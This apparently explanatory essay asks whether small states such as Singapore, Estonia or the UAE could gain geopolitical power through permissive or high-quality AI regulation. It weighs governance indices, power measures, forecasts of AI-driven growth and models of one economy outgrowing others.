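# Can Small States Gain Geopolitical Power Through Better AI Regulation?

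## What do "small state", "regulatory quality" and "power" mean here?

Governments decide which uses of artificial intelligence (AI) to allow on their territory, on what conditions, and how long companies wait for a decision when they apply for permission. These policies differ a good deal between countries, so a driverless taxi can be carrying passengers in one country while regulators next door are still considering the application. Some writers think a small state that lets companies do sooner what larger states delay might grow much faster than those states, and might gain influence as it becomes richer.

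The question is whether a small, well-governed state can gain power over larger ones by regulating AI better than they do. If it can, it also matters whether the gain comes from looser rules or from rules that are well written and well administered.

### How small is small

A small state here is one whose population and gross domestic product (GDP) are both small compared with those of the powers it deals with, however rich its people are. GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year. The definition sets no fixed threshold. The table gives rounded figures for 2025, in US dollars at market exchange rates, for three small states and the two largest powers.

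| | Population | GDP | GDP per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6.1 million | $570 billion | $93,000 |
| Estonia | 1.4 million | $47 billion | $34,000 |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 11 million | $570 billion | $52,000 |
| United States | 340 million | $30.6 trillion | $90,000 |
| China | 1.4 billion | $19.4 trillion | $14,000 |

Singapore produces slightly more per head than the United States, but its economy is less than 2% the size of the American one. It produces nearly seven times as much per head as China, whose total output is 34 times Singapore's. Much of the disagreement about small states and power depends on whether one looks at output per head or total output.

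### Allowing more, regulating well, and getting things done

Someone who calls a country "good for AI" may mean that it has permissive rules, high regulatory quality or strong state capacity. Permissiveness is how much the rules allow, whether or not they are well designed. Regulatory quality is how well a government designs and applies rules that let private business develop. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, for example by issuing permits, collecting taxes and running digital services.

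An invented example shows the difference between a rule's strictness, its quality and the regulator's capacity to apply it. Suppose one country forbids hospitals to use an AI system that reads X-rays until a regulator has approved it. The regulator publishes the error rate that a system must beat, decides within ninety days and gives reasons when it refuses. The law also establishes who pays if the system misses a tumour. The country next door requires no approval, but its law doesn't establish who pays, so insurers won't cover the hospitals, and the health minister can order any system switched off by letter. The first country's rule is both stricter and better, and a developer could easily have its product in use there first. Now suppose that the first country's regulator employs four examiners and has a two-year backlog. The statute is as good as before, but the regulator lacks the capacity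 to meet the ninety-day deadline.

This does not mean that strict rules are good for business. The country next door could still require no approval, but pass a clear liability law and abolish the minister's letter. It would then be both permissive and well regulated. Advocates of the small-state strategy usually have that combination in mind, so when a country succeeds, it is hard to tell whether permissiveness or regulatory quality was responsible.

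Some evidence suggests that good rules are easier to produce than good administration. The World Bank's Business Ready project scores the business climate separately for the quality of regulations, public services and operational efficiency, which is roughly how smoothly things go for firms in practice. In the 2024 results, as reported by the foreign-investment publication fDi Intelligence, Hungary led on regulations, only 4.75 points ahead of tenth-placed Croatia. The gap between first and tenth was 8.8 points for public services, where Estonia led, and 14.55 for operational efficiency, where Singapore led. Norman Loayza, the World Bank director in charge, concluded that governments find it easier to enact good regulations than to provide the services they require. If so, rivals can copy a small state's statute much faster than they can build an office like the one that administers it.

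The UAE shows how easily these terms can be confused. *How the UAE's zero-bureaucracy model could help unlock jobs globally* (Bjerde and bin Taliah, 2026) credits a government programme with removing more than 15,000 unnecessary procedures. (One author is a World Bank executive and the other a UAE official, so this is advocacy.) Removing a procedure saves time but does not legalise anything that was previously illegal. This is simplification, which counts towards regulatory quality and capacity much more than towards permissiveness. The same is true of the country's rise of six places to fifth in the E-Government Development Index, a United Nations ranking of digital government, which Emirates 24|7 reported in November (*UAE rises to fifth globally in E-Government Development Index*, 2026). The ranking is a fair sign of capacity but shows almost nothing about what the UAE lets an AI company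 do.

### The World Bank's indicator

Most cross-country research on this subject uses one measure, the Regulatory Quality score in the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators. The Bank publishes six indicators for over 200 economies, going back to 1996. Another of the six, Government Effectiveness, covers public services, the civil service and the credibility of policy. It is closer to a measure of state capacity.

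The Bank collects no new data for the scores. The full set of indicators draws on 35 existing sources, made up of 14 surveys of households and firms and 21 expert assessments (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*). Sixteen of these sources feed Regulatory Quality. All of them record what managers and country analysts think of the rules, rather than the content of the laws.

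The Bank's staff first rescale every answer to run from 0 to 1, so that a 2 on a scale from 1 to 4 becomes 0.33. They then average the questions within each source, so that a long questionnaire doesn't count for more than a short one. Finally, they treat each source's average as a noisy measure of the true quality of regulation, which can't be observed directly. The model is y = α + β(g + ε), where y is the source's figure for a country, g is the true quality of regulation there, ε is the source's error, and α and β correct for differences in how generously sources score and how widely they spread their scores. The model estimates how large each source's errors tend to be and gives more weight to the more precise sources. The result usually lies between about −2.5 and 2.5. Since the 2025 revision, the Bank also converts it to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 represents a hypothetical country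 with the top score from every globally representative source.

Because the model estimates the errors, it also gives each score a margin, a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the model's assumptions hold. According to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the margin for a country with one source is about twice that for a country with five, and countries typically have about nine sources. Putting those figures into the model's formula, and assuming equally precise sources, gives a wide typical margin of roughly 0.3 either way.

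HistorySaid's *Bahrain – Regulatory Quality 2025*, which republishes the Bank's figures, ranks Singapore first with 2.35, Luxembourg second with 2.03 and the United States sixteenth with 1.49. With margins of 0.3, Singapore is clearly ahead of the United States but only doubtfully ahead of Luxembourg, and the United States is not clearly behind Luxembourg. Neither Estonia nor the UAE is in the first seventeen. In the site's older table, *Regulatory Quality – Ranking 2021*, Estonia was sixteenth and the UAE thirty-seventh. So one of the three small states ranks first on this measure, and Estonia and the UAE have respectable positions. Movements of a few places mean very little. Singapore's rank on the related indicator for corruption went from sixth to eighth to fifth on score changes of about two points in a hundred or less, according to *Worldwide Governance Indicators* from CPIB, the country's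 own anti-corruption agency.

The *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025), published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, ranks Singapore fifth overall, and WIPO's country profile ranks it first in the world for institutions. The institutions ranking is not fully independent of the World Bank's Regulatory Quality score, because WIPO uses that score as one of its inputs.

The larger difficulty is that the questions behind the World Bank's *Regulatory Quality (RQ)* score mix all three of the ideas above. Some are about permissiveness, such as price controls, the burden of regulation, or whether labour rules hinder business. Others concern design and application, such as unstable policy, the handling of disputes, and enforcement. A few, like the efficiency of tax collection, are about capacity. A country also scores higher for protecting intellectual property and for competition law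 that works, both of which restrict what firms can do, so a high score can't show that a country is lax. None of the questions mentions AI, so using the score to predict how a government will treat AI means assuming that general competence extends to AI.

Expectations, ideology and recent events can also colour perceptions, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. An analyst who knows that Singapore is rich may rate its regulators more highly for that reason. A study would then find that good regulation goes with wealth partly because wealth had raised the ratings. But governments and officials can game measures that track specific rules. The World Bank's Doing Business ranking, for example, concentrated on reducing regulatory burdens. According to The Edge Malaysia (2024), the Bank dropped it in 2021 after an independent inquiry found that senior leaders had pressed staff to alter data in China's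 favour. The inquiry also found irregularities that had lifted other countries, including the UAE.

### Power as resources and power as influence

"Power" can mean resources, such as output, soldiers, technology and territory, or influence, which the political scientist Robert Dahl defined as getting someone to do what they would not otherwise do. The small-state argument needs both. In the small-state argument, faster growth gives a small state more resources, and its influence leads larger states to change their own laws.

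GDP is the usual measure of a country's resources. The American political scientist Michael Beckley thinks it is a poor one, because a country with a huge population has to feed, police and protect all those people before it has anything left to use abroad. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a set of scholarly reviews of Beckley's book, describes his alternative, which subtracts each country's liabilities from its assets. As a shortcut, Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per head, using GDP per head as a proxy for how efficiently a state turns output into military strength. He used this measure mainly to compare the United States with China. Based on the figures in the table above, China's GDP is 63% of America's, but its Beckley score is only about 10% of America's.

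For small states the arithmetic is striking. GDP per head is GDP divided by population, so the measure is

GDP × (GDP ÷ population) = GDP² ÷ population.

At a fixed population, doubling GDP quadruples the score. A state of 6 million people has the same score as a state of 340 million if its GDP is about 13% of the larger state's. This is because their scores are equal when the square of the ratio of their GDPs equals the ratio of their populations, and √(6 ÷ 340) ≈ 0.133.

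If the large state is the United States, 13% of its GDP is about $4 trillion. To reach that, Singapore would have to multiply its output by seven while American output stayed the same, producing nearly $680,000 per head. It would have to multiply its output by 54 to match American GDP outright, so the 13% yardstick requires far less growth.

The measure probably overstates the power of small rich states. Because it divides by population, of two countries with the same GDP, the one with half the people gets twice the score. At market exchange rates Luxembourg, with 680,000 people and an output of about $100 billion, scores higher than India, though India is clearly the stronger power. Adjusting for India's lower prices puts it far ahead again. *Economic capability 2035* (2026), from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, does this by applying the "Beckley formula" to forecasts of GDP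 at purchasing power parity, but gives the result a weight of just 0.83% in the institute's power index. The adjustment doesn't solve the underlying problem, because a high income per head is a poor substitute for strengths that depend on absolute size, such as a large army, a nuclear submarine fleet or territory to fall back on. In some small states, a large part of GDP is also profit that belongs to foreigners. Beckley devised the measure for great powers, and a city-state is far outside that range. It seems safest to treat the 13% as the least a small state would need, and probably well short of enough.

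Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, urges governments to measure geopolitical weight by who holds which step of a supply chain instead of by economic scale or military spending. The standard example is ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines print the circuits on advanced chips. A step with so few suppliers that they can deny it to others is called a chokepoint. Liu illustrates the limits of chokepoints with Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, after which South Korea began making its own. Permissive rules alone do not create a chokepoint, which must be something others need and can't get elsewhere.

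### From chips to services

AI depends on a long supply chain. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips using specialised software. A handful of factories, the most advanced of them in Taiwan, make the chips with machines from companies such as ASML, and other plants package and test them. Operators then install the chips by the thousand in data centres, which need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity. The chips and data centres together are usually called "compute".

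Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. A developer trains a model by using compute to adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Running the finished model also takes compute each time someone uses it. Some developers publish a model's numbers so that anybody with enough chips can run it, while others keep them private and sell access over the internet. In the last step, a hospital, bank or taxi firm builds the model into a service.

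The early steps are very concentrated. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance (the computing power of linked AI chips) at about 75% in May 2025 and the Chinese share at 15%, which left about 10% for everyone else. In 2024 the United States produced forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three. Segal names three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as the largest sources of innovation in the field.

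A small state's own rules mainly affect the other end of the supply chain. It can decide quickly whether a data centre may connect to the grid, what data a developer may train on, and whether a hospital may act on a model's output. It has no say over who may buy the chips or whether a foreign developer keeps selling it access to the model.

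## Why might a permissive small state outgrow larger ones?

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, made the case for the small state almost in passing in an interview that Wiblin and Harris published as *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (2024). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental work a person can.) He described an economy in which AI systems and robots do nearly all the work. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that such an economy might have to build thousands of nuclear power stations every couple of months, when the whole world now builds perhaps a dozen a year. He found it hard to believe that people would allow it.

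Shulman granted that rich countries restrict building, and that legal limits in New York and San Francisco push housing prices to several times the cost of construction. But China and Dubai have built whole cities very quickly, and governments allow more building when they gain more from it. A place that chose to become a "regulatory haven" could therefore host enormous industrial output fairly soon. For example, if the United States refused to allow the construction that would raise incomes to a million dollars per person, and the UAE could multiply its income a hundredfold by allowing it, Shulman thought the UAE would go ahead. He also expected that seeing this would push more restrictive countries to change their rules.

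He offered the hundredfold figure as an illustration and didn't derive it. A hundredfold increase in the UAE's present GDP would bring it to $57 trillion, more than the United States and China now produce together.

A country of 11 million could produce that much only if output stopped depending on the number of workers. At present, a country with twice as many workers produces roughly twice as much, once it has built the extra capital they need. Extra computers haven't had that effect, because they do only a small part of the economy's work. Shulman roughly estimates that each doubling of the world's computing power has raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. If machines could do all the other tasks too, adding machines would raise output as adding workers does, and factories can make machines much faster than a country can raise and train children. He calculated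 that capturing 5 to 10% of the sunlight reaching Earth would supply about a million watts per person. That would run 50,000 computers per person if each did the work of a human brain on the 20 watts a brain uses.

### The argument in seven premises

Shulman was answering an objection in conversation, so it helps to set the steps out separately, with the evidence that bears on each.

1. AI and robots can replace most human labour. Economists published many estimates of the effect on growth in 2025 and 2026, and the estimates differ enormously.
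2. Rules then limit growth more than technology does. Recent work on bottlenecks matters here, because a law can be a bottleneck.
3. Some state will permit what others forbid. The evidence is mostly historical, and concerns how well governments have kept to a common line on nuclear weapons, nuclear power and genetically modified crops.
4. Capital and machines will move to that state. Dubai's growth is Shulman's precedent, and restrictions on who may buy advanced chips count against it.
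5. The host keeps much of the gain. Shulman assumes this, and the accounts of earlier regulatory havens are the nearest test.
6. Output becomes power. Beckley's measure suggests that a state of six million needs at least 13% of American output.
7. Larger rivals neither copy the policy nor stop it in time. Britain's attempt to keep its industrial machinery at home is relevant, and so is the arithmetic of overtaking.

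The conclusion depends on all seven premises. Someone who gave each an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give the conclusion only a 21% chance. But the premises aren't independent. The more AI can do, the more reason some government has to allow it, and the more reason investors have to go there. Larger gains also give rivals more reason to copy the policy or stop it, so the last premise becomes less likely as the others become more likely.

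### How much could AI raise growth?

Growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines, according to the economists Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the theory. This theoretical case doesn't require AI to make brilliant discoveries. Automating research would speed up the change, but might not be enough to produce it alone.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put numbers on this. By explosive growth they mean world output rising by more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. In one of their simpler models, output is

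Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3,

where L is the number of workers, human or digital, K is capital, and A is the level of technology, which stays constant. Savings can pay for digital workers as well as for buildings and machines, so L and K grow together. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if a digital worker costs less than about $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at $15,000, based on hardware prices in 2023 and a middling estimate of how much computation a brain does. At that cost an economy has to save about 20% of its output, which is ordinary for a Western country and well below what Singapore has saved in the past.

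The result is sensitive to the cost. If the brain does ten times as much computation as assumed, explosive growth looks unlikely at those hardware prices. The $15,000 also excludes the price of a robot. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a price of around $100,000 for an industrial welding robot, and if every digital worker needed one, their formula would require the economy to save 83% of its output. Explosive growth would therefore require either much cheaper robots or most digital workers to do desk jobs.

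Economists who expect slower growth tend to concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks "weak links", because production needs all of its tasks and a surplus of one is a poor replacement for another. A computer can invert a matrix at lightning speed, as Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Suppose machines could do a share s of the economy's work, measured by cost, in unlimited quantities. Output would rise by a factor of

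(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)),

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Unlimited automation of all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would then raise output by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.5 it would raise output by half.

Erdil and Besiroglu also work through a case with σ at 0.5 and get a hundredfold increase. In that case, machines do 90% of tasks at almost no cost, and all the labour and capital that used to do those tasks moves to the remaining tenth. So the two papers agree more about the mechanism than their conclusions suggest. In both, most of the gain comes when almost everything is automated, but they disagree about how soon that will happen.

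Jones and Tonetti simulate future economic growth under two assumptions. If machines keep improving as they have across American private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because general-purpose robots should match human workers by about 2030, and attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to that date. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, includes an illustrative calculation in which output becomes infinite within six years, though it leaves out the weak links.

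Estimates for the next ten years are much lower. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, cite the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to American GDP over a decade. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates that language models will add about 20% over ten years. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI can take over (19.9%), the productivity gain on those tasks (175.1%) and labour's share of costs (57%). The productivity figure extrapolates from experiments with consultants, analysts and managers, so it may not apply to the rest of the workforce. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but expects only a modest effect on growth for a decade or two.

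*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can work in any home or factory. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for American growth by 2050 was only 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, which has the same title, gives an 80% range of 1% to 7% for the rapid scenario. Several economists doubted that any developed country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. Others pointed to the years it takes to build power plants and data centres, or to the decades between the spread of electricity and its effect on productivity.

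These forecasts only partly weaken the small-state argument. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into businesses might delay its use. Regulation may therefore be part of the reason respondents forecast only 3.5% growth even with very capable AI, and a haven could avoid that regulation. But the survey doesn't show how much of the shortfall is due to regulation, and a haven would still have to wait for its power plants.

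Some economists expect far more. Phil Trammell, one of the two economists who reviewed the theory of full automation, told Epoch AI, a research group, that growth ten times faster than today's was more likely than not within fifty years. He thought the pressure of military competition roughly offset the chance that governments would hold growth down for safety's sake. He also warned that real GDP, which weights each good by its share of spending, might rise quite slowly even as the world changed beyond recognition. If so, a small state could become much stronger than its GDP would indicate. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including Acemoglu, signed a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster. The announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), gives no growth rate, so a signatory could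 still hold almost any of the views above.

### Could regulation hold growth back?

The small-state argument assumes that rules substantially affect growth, because otherwise a haven would have nothing to offer. It also assumes that governments cannot all enforce strict rules together, because then no haven could exist.

Erdil and Besiroglu took seriously the possibility that regulation could prevent explosive growth across the world. Training the most capable models takes a huge amount of computing hardware, which is hard to hide, so a government can restrict the largest training runs. It can also forbid AI to work without human supervision in courts or hospitals, or interpret copyright law so strictly that developers run short of training data. A frightening accident might persuade many governments to do these things at once.

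They question how long such rules would last. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling. In computer vision, it has halved every 9 to 16 months, depending on the estimate. The human brain shows that intelligence needs very little energy and data in principle. As training gets cheaper, more people can afford it, and enforcement eventually requires surveillance on a scale no government has attempted. Governments would have to keep this up together for decades while giving up a possible tenfold increase in output.

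Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than nuclear energy regulation. Arms control has had some effect, but several states have built weapons in spite of it. Shulman drew the same contrast in the interview with Wiblin and Harris, though Erdil and Besiroglu thank him for comments, so the agreement isn't independent. Safety rules made nuclear power uncompetitive in most countries, but no country lost the Cold War because it lacked civilian reactors. France got cheap electricity from its reactors but couldn't export it to the whole world. A single country that allows genetically modified crops likewise captures little of the technology's potential benefit. An automated economy, by contrast, could start in a few permissive places and spread to their trading partners, and later to the oceans and space.

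The comparison with nuclear arms weakens the case for small states. The great powers were among the first to build the bomb, and most small states never did. If AI promises a similar advantage, large states have a strong reason to drop their own restrictions early, and a small state's permissive rules would then no longer set it apart. The small-state argument works best if AI is valuable enough to make one country very rich but not alarming enough to make the United States and China respond.

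Erdil and Besiroglu cite the case of England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and banned the export of machinery. From the 1780s onwards smugglers often took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and by the 1840s the government had given up and repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu take this as evidence that governments can't contain a technology with such large economic benefits, and think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. A small state might therefore obtain technology that others want to keep from it, but it would lose its own lead in the same way. However, a skilled mechanic could reproduce the smuggled machines from memory or a drawing, which isn't true of an advanced chip.

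Jones and Tonetti's model suggests a better reason to think that permissive rules could matter. If machines became able to do everything, but a large country's laws reserved 5% of essential tasks for people, unlimited automation of the other 95% would raise output about 3.6-fold, with σ at 0.3. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the reserved tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. A small state without those laws would keep accelerating.

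Permissive rules can help a small state outgrow larger ones in this way only once machines can do the last few tasks that still need humans. Until then, those tasks limit its growth as they do everywhere else. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines improve at the pace typical of private business, an economy where some tasks always need humans grows almost identically for the next 75 years to one where none do.

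Wiblin also objected that people want more safety as they get richer. After two or three doublings of their income, they might prefer to slow down, and better monitoring could help countries agree to do so. Shulman accepted much of this and thought even an enthusiast for growth might settle for an economy that doubled every year instead of every month. But he argued that a country can ban nuclear power on its own, while a real slowdown would need an agreement among the great powers because each country would fear that the others were racing ahead. He thought such an agreement was possible, but considered it open to debate whether its chances were 10% or 90%. Trammell suggested in the Epoch AI interview that richer people might instead become less willing to give up consumption for safety if new products were desirable enough.

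### Would the machines come, and who would gain?

As evidence that capital would move, Shulman cites the UAE, which built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi, and has tried to expand its economy beyond oil, by offering businesses a favourable environment. Most of what he describes is permissiveness, but building a city quickly also takes state capacity. He expects AI to help by cheaply doing the work of lawyers who deal with paperwork and officials who process it. Restrictive countries would get the same help, and they have more paperwork to clear, so this could reduce a haven's advantage.

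Dubai is also a weaker precedent for AI than for construction. Anyone can buy steel and concrete, but the United States and some of its partners already limit who may buy advanced AI chips, as Shulman mentioned elsewhere in the interview. Investors who are eager to build in a haven may therefore be unable to bring the hardware.

He said even less about who would keep the profit. A country's GDP includes the profits of foreign owners. Suppose foreign companies owned all the new machines in a haven, and the host kept a fifth of the machines' output through taxes, rents and local wages. If GDP then rose a hundredfold, the income of the host and its people would rise about 21-fold. That would still be a huge improvement, but most of the new wealth would go to the foreign owners.

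### How long does overtaking take?

Suppose a rival's economy is 50 times as large as the small state's and grows by 3% a year. If the small state grows at a constant rate g, the number of years it needs to catch up is

t = ln 50 ÷ ln((1 + g) ÷ 1.03).

The table gives the result for three growth rates. It also shows how long the small state needs to reach 13% of the rival's output, the threshold from Beckley's measure, and how far ahead the rival stays if it adopts the same policy after three years and then grows at the same rate.

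| Small state's growth | Years to overtake | Years to reach 13% | Rival's size if it copies after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 60 | 29 | 41 times larger |
| 30% a year | 17 | 8 | 25 times larger |
| Doubling every year | 6 | 3 | 7 times larger |

Under the economists' median forecasts, overtaking would take far longer, about 400 years if the small state grew at 3.5% and the rival at 2.5%. Growth of 7%, the top of the economists' 80% range for rapid progress, would cut that to about 90 years. A one-time gain of 20% over a decade, which the rival missed entirely, would reduce the gap from 50-fold to 42-fold. A permissive small state would have good reason to want any of these gains for its people, but they wouldn't make it a great power within the lifetime of anyone now in government.

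Even if a small state's economy doubles every year, it won't overtake a larger rival that reacts quickly. Once both economies double every year, the small state stays at about a seventh of its rival's size. That is just above the 13% threshold, which is itself a generous measure of a small state's power. If the rival waited four years, roughly one electoral term, it would still be three and a half times the small state's size. To overtake within three years, the small state would have to double its output about every six months from the start, before it had built most of the power stations and factories that such growth requires.

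Shulman expects a successful haven to make restrictive countries reconsider. If he is right, the haven's influence will limit how much its share of world output grows, because it will stop gaining on larger states once they follow its example.

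## Does faster growth from AI favour small or large economies?

The overtaking times above assume that each economy grows at a steady rate. If machines did all the work, the growth rate might instead rise from year to year, because the machines would build more machines and improve the designs. Economists call this superexponential growth. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out when superexponential growth occurs. Progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth speeds up if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

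An early lead can then widen enormously, so it matters whether it goes to the country that starts with the most output or the one that starts first.

### Why larger economies pull away

Tom Davidson, a co-author of that paper, worked through the consequences for countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, and Davidson describes the essay as speculative. He begins with countries that neither trade nor copy from one another. Each follows the equation

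Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the country's starting output, t is the time in years and k is a constant, the same for every country. The equation follows from assuming that a country's growth rate is k times its output. An economy that doubles in size therefore doubles its growth rate too, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Output becomes infinite at t = 1 ÷ (kY₀). No real economy could do that, so the equation can only describe the period before some limit slows growth down.

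Suppose one country produces eight times as much as another, roughly the ratio between the United States and Britain. If both grew at the same rate, the ratio would stay at eight. Under Davidson's equation, the larger country's growth rate starts out eight times as high as the smaller one's. When the larger country's output has doubled, it is 15 times the smaller country's, and when it has grown tenfold, it is 71 times the smaller country's.

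Davidson also explains this as a lead in time. If one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow by 3% a year, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. It keeps that lead as growth speeds up. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the larger economy is 128 times the size of the other.

### Trade, supply chains and copying

Countries trade, so each one's growth depends partly on what the others produce. Davidson concludes that the largest trading bloc, rather than the largest country, would grow fastest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow without trade, the countries producing the other three-quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

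He thinks the United States might get there by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 70% of world output. The same rise would take China's share to two-thirds. The United States and its main allies together already produce just over half.

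Singapore and the UAE each produce about 0.5% of world output, and an eightfold rise would take either to 4%. To reach half, either would have to multiply its output about 200 times while the rest of the world didn't grow at all. Davidson doubts that even the United States could go from a quarter to a half through clever trade deals, because its share would shrink towards zero if the talks failed. A small state would bargain from a far weaker position. But a small member of a large bloc can use the bloc's inventions and sell to its customers, so despite its size it grows at about the bloc's pace and keeps about the same share.

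Another difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs for growth. The United States, for instance, can't produce advanced chips without Dutch machines. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually. This answer doesn't apply to small states, because they would lose more than large ones. Singapore imports nearly all its food and fuel as well as its machinery.

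Davidson is much less sure about technological diffusion. The leader has to discover each new technology, while followers can buy it, take it apart or steal the plans. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting technology that already existed. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce merely by announcing it with a graph showing how its performance rose with computing power. To prevent diffusion, a government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad.

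He expects considerable diffusion by default, because AI can provide expertise but not factories. An American AI company could earn a lot by telling German workers how to build robots with German machines. Those robots would be in Germany, and so would the robots they went on to build. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so most of the new machines would be too. That would frustrate an American attempt to dominate the world economy, but it wouldn't favour a small haven, which has few factories. Machines would multiply mainly where industry already exists, unless the rules there drove them away.

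Davidson last considers the objection that breaking away sets a precedent. If 51 equal partners out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. They might foresee this and all prefer to stay together. Davidson isn't convinced, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a national government can stop part of its own country from breaking away. But a small state in the winning bloc would have good reason to worry, because the others would lose little output if they excluded it next.

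Davidson tentatively concludes that the United States or China could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks this is most likely to happen if the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

### What if the small state starts first?

The small-state argument relies on starting earlier, which Davidson's equation can also represent. Let the small state's output be 1 and the large state's 50, and let k be 0.3, so that the small state starts by growing at 30% a year. The large state's rules keep its output flat. The small state catches up when

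1 ÷ (1 − 0.3t) = 50, which gives t = 0.98 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3 years.

At a steady 30% a year, the small state would have needed 15 years to catch up. But it overtakes the large state only if the large state waits the whole 3.3 years to change its rules. If the large state changes them after three years, the small state has reached 10, and the large state, still at 50, starts growing five times as fast. The small state also stays behind if the large state acts earlier, because in this equation the larger economy always grows faster.

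In the example, the large state would begin by growing at 1,500% a year, and its output would become infinite in less than a month. This unrealistic result arises because the equation treats a large economy as a technologically advanced one. By Davidson's method of counting leads in years, a country 50 times as large as another is 132 years ahead when both grow by 3% a year. The United States produces 54 times as much as Singapore, but Singapore uses much the same machines and produces slightly more per head.

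Size may still help, since a country that makes more machines gets more practice at making them cheaply. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) uses the way costs have fallen with experience in other industries to estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Its figure for the economy as a whole is three doublings. Davidson's equation corresponds to the low end of the range for robots, where size matters most. The table repeats the race for three values of the number of doublings, applied to total output. The small state starts at 30% growth a year in every row.

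| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Large state's growth rate when it starts | Years the small state needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Davidson's equation) | 1,500% a year | 3.3 |
| 3 | 110% a year | 7.3 |
| 5 | 66% a year | 9.0 |

In the lower rows, the large state's advantage is much smaller, but the small state takes longer to catch up. In every row, the large state stays ahead permanently if it starts sooner than the time in the last column.

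The result is very different if a country's growth rate depends on how long it has been automating rather than on its size. Both states then go through the same acceleration, one later than the other. An economy 50 times as large is 5.6 doublings ahead, so the small state eventually overtakes the large one if its head start is longer than the time 5.6 doublings take at the top growth rate. It needs a head start of 5.6 years if economies eventually double every year, but less than six months if they eventually double every month.

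Large economies probably have an advantage, but a limited one. They have more researchers and more factories to learn from, but knowledge crosses borders. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also argues that more researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into useful parts and combine the results. If they can't, a large country gets less benefit from its size.

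### The argument over head starts

A commenter on Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* wrote that "even a small nation could easily outgrow the rest of the world" if it had a sizeable lead in automating AI research and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. He thought a lead of years would definitely be enough and a lead of months might be.

The commenter is almost certainly Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He refers to Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) as his own earlier post. (A decisive strategic advantage is a lead big enough to dominate the world.)

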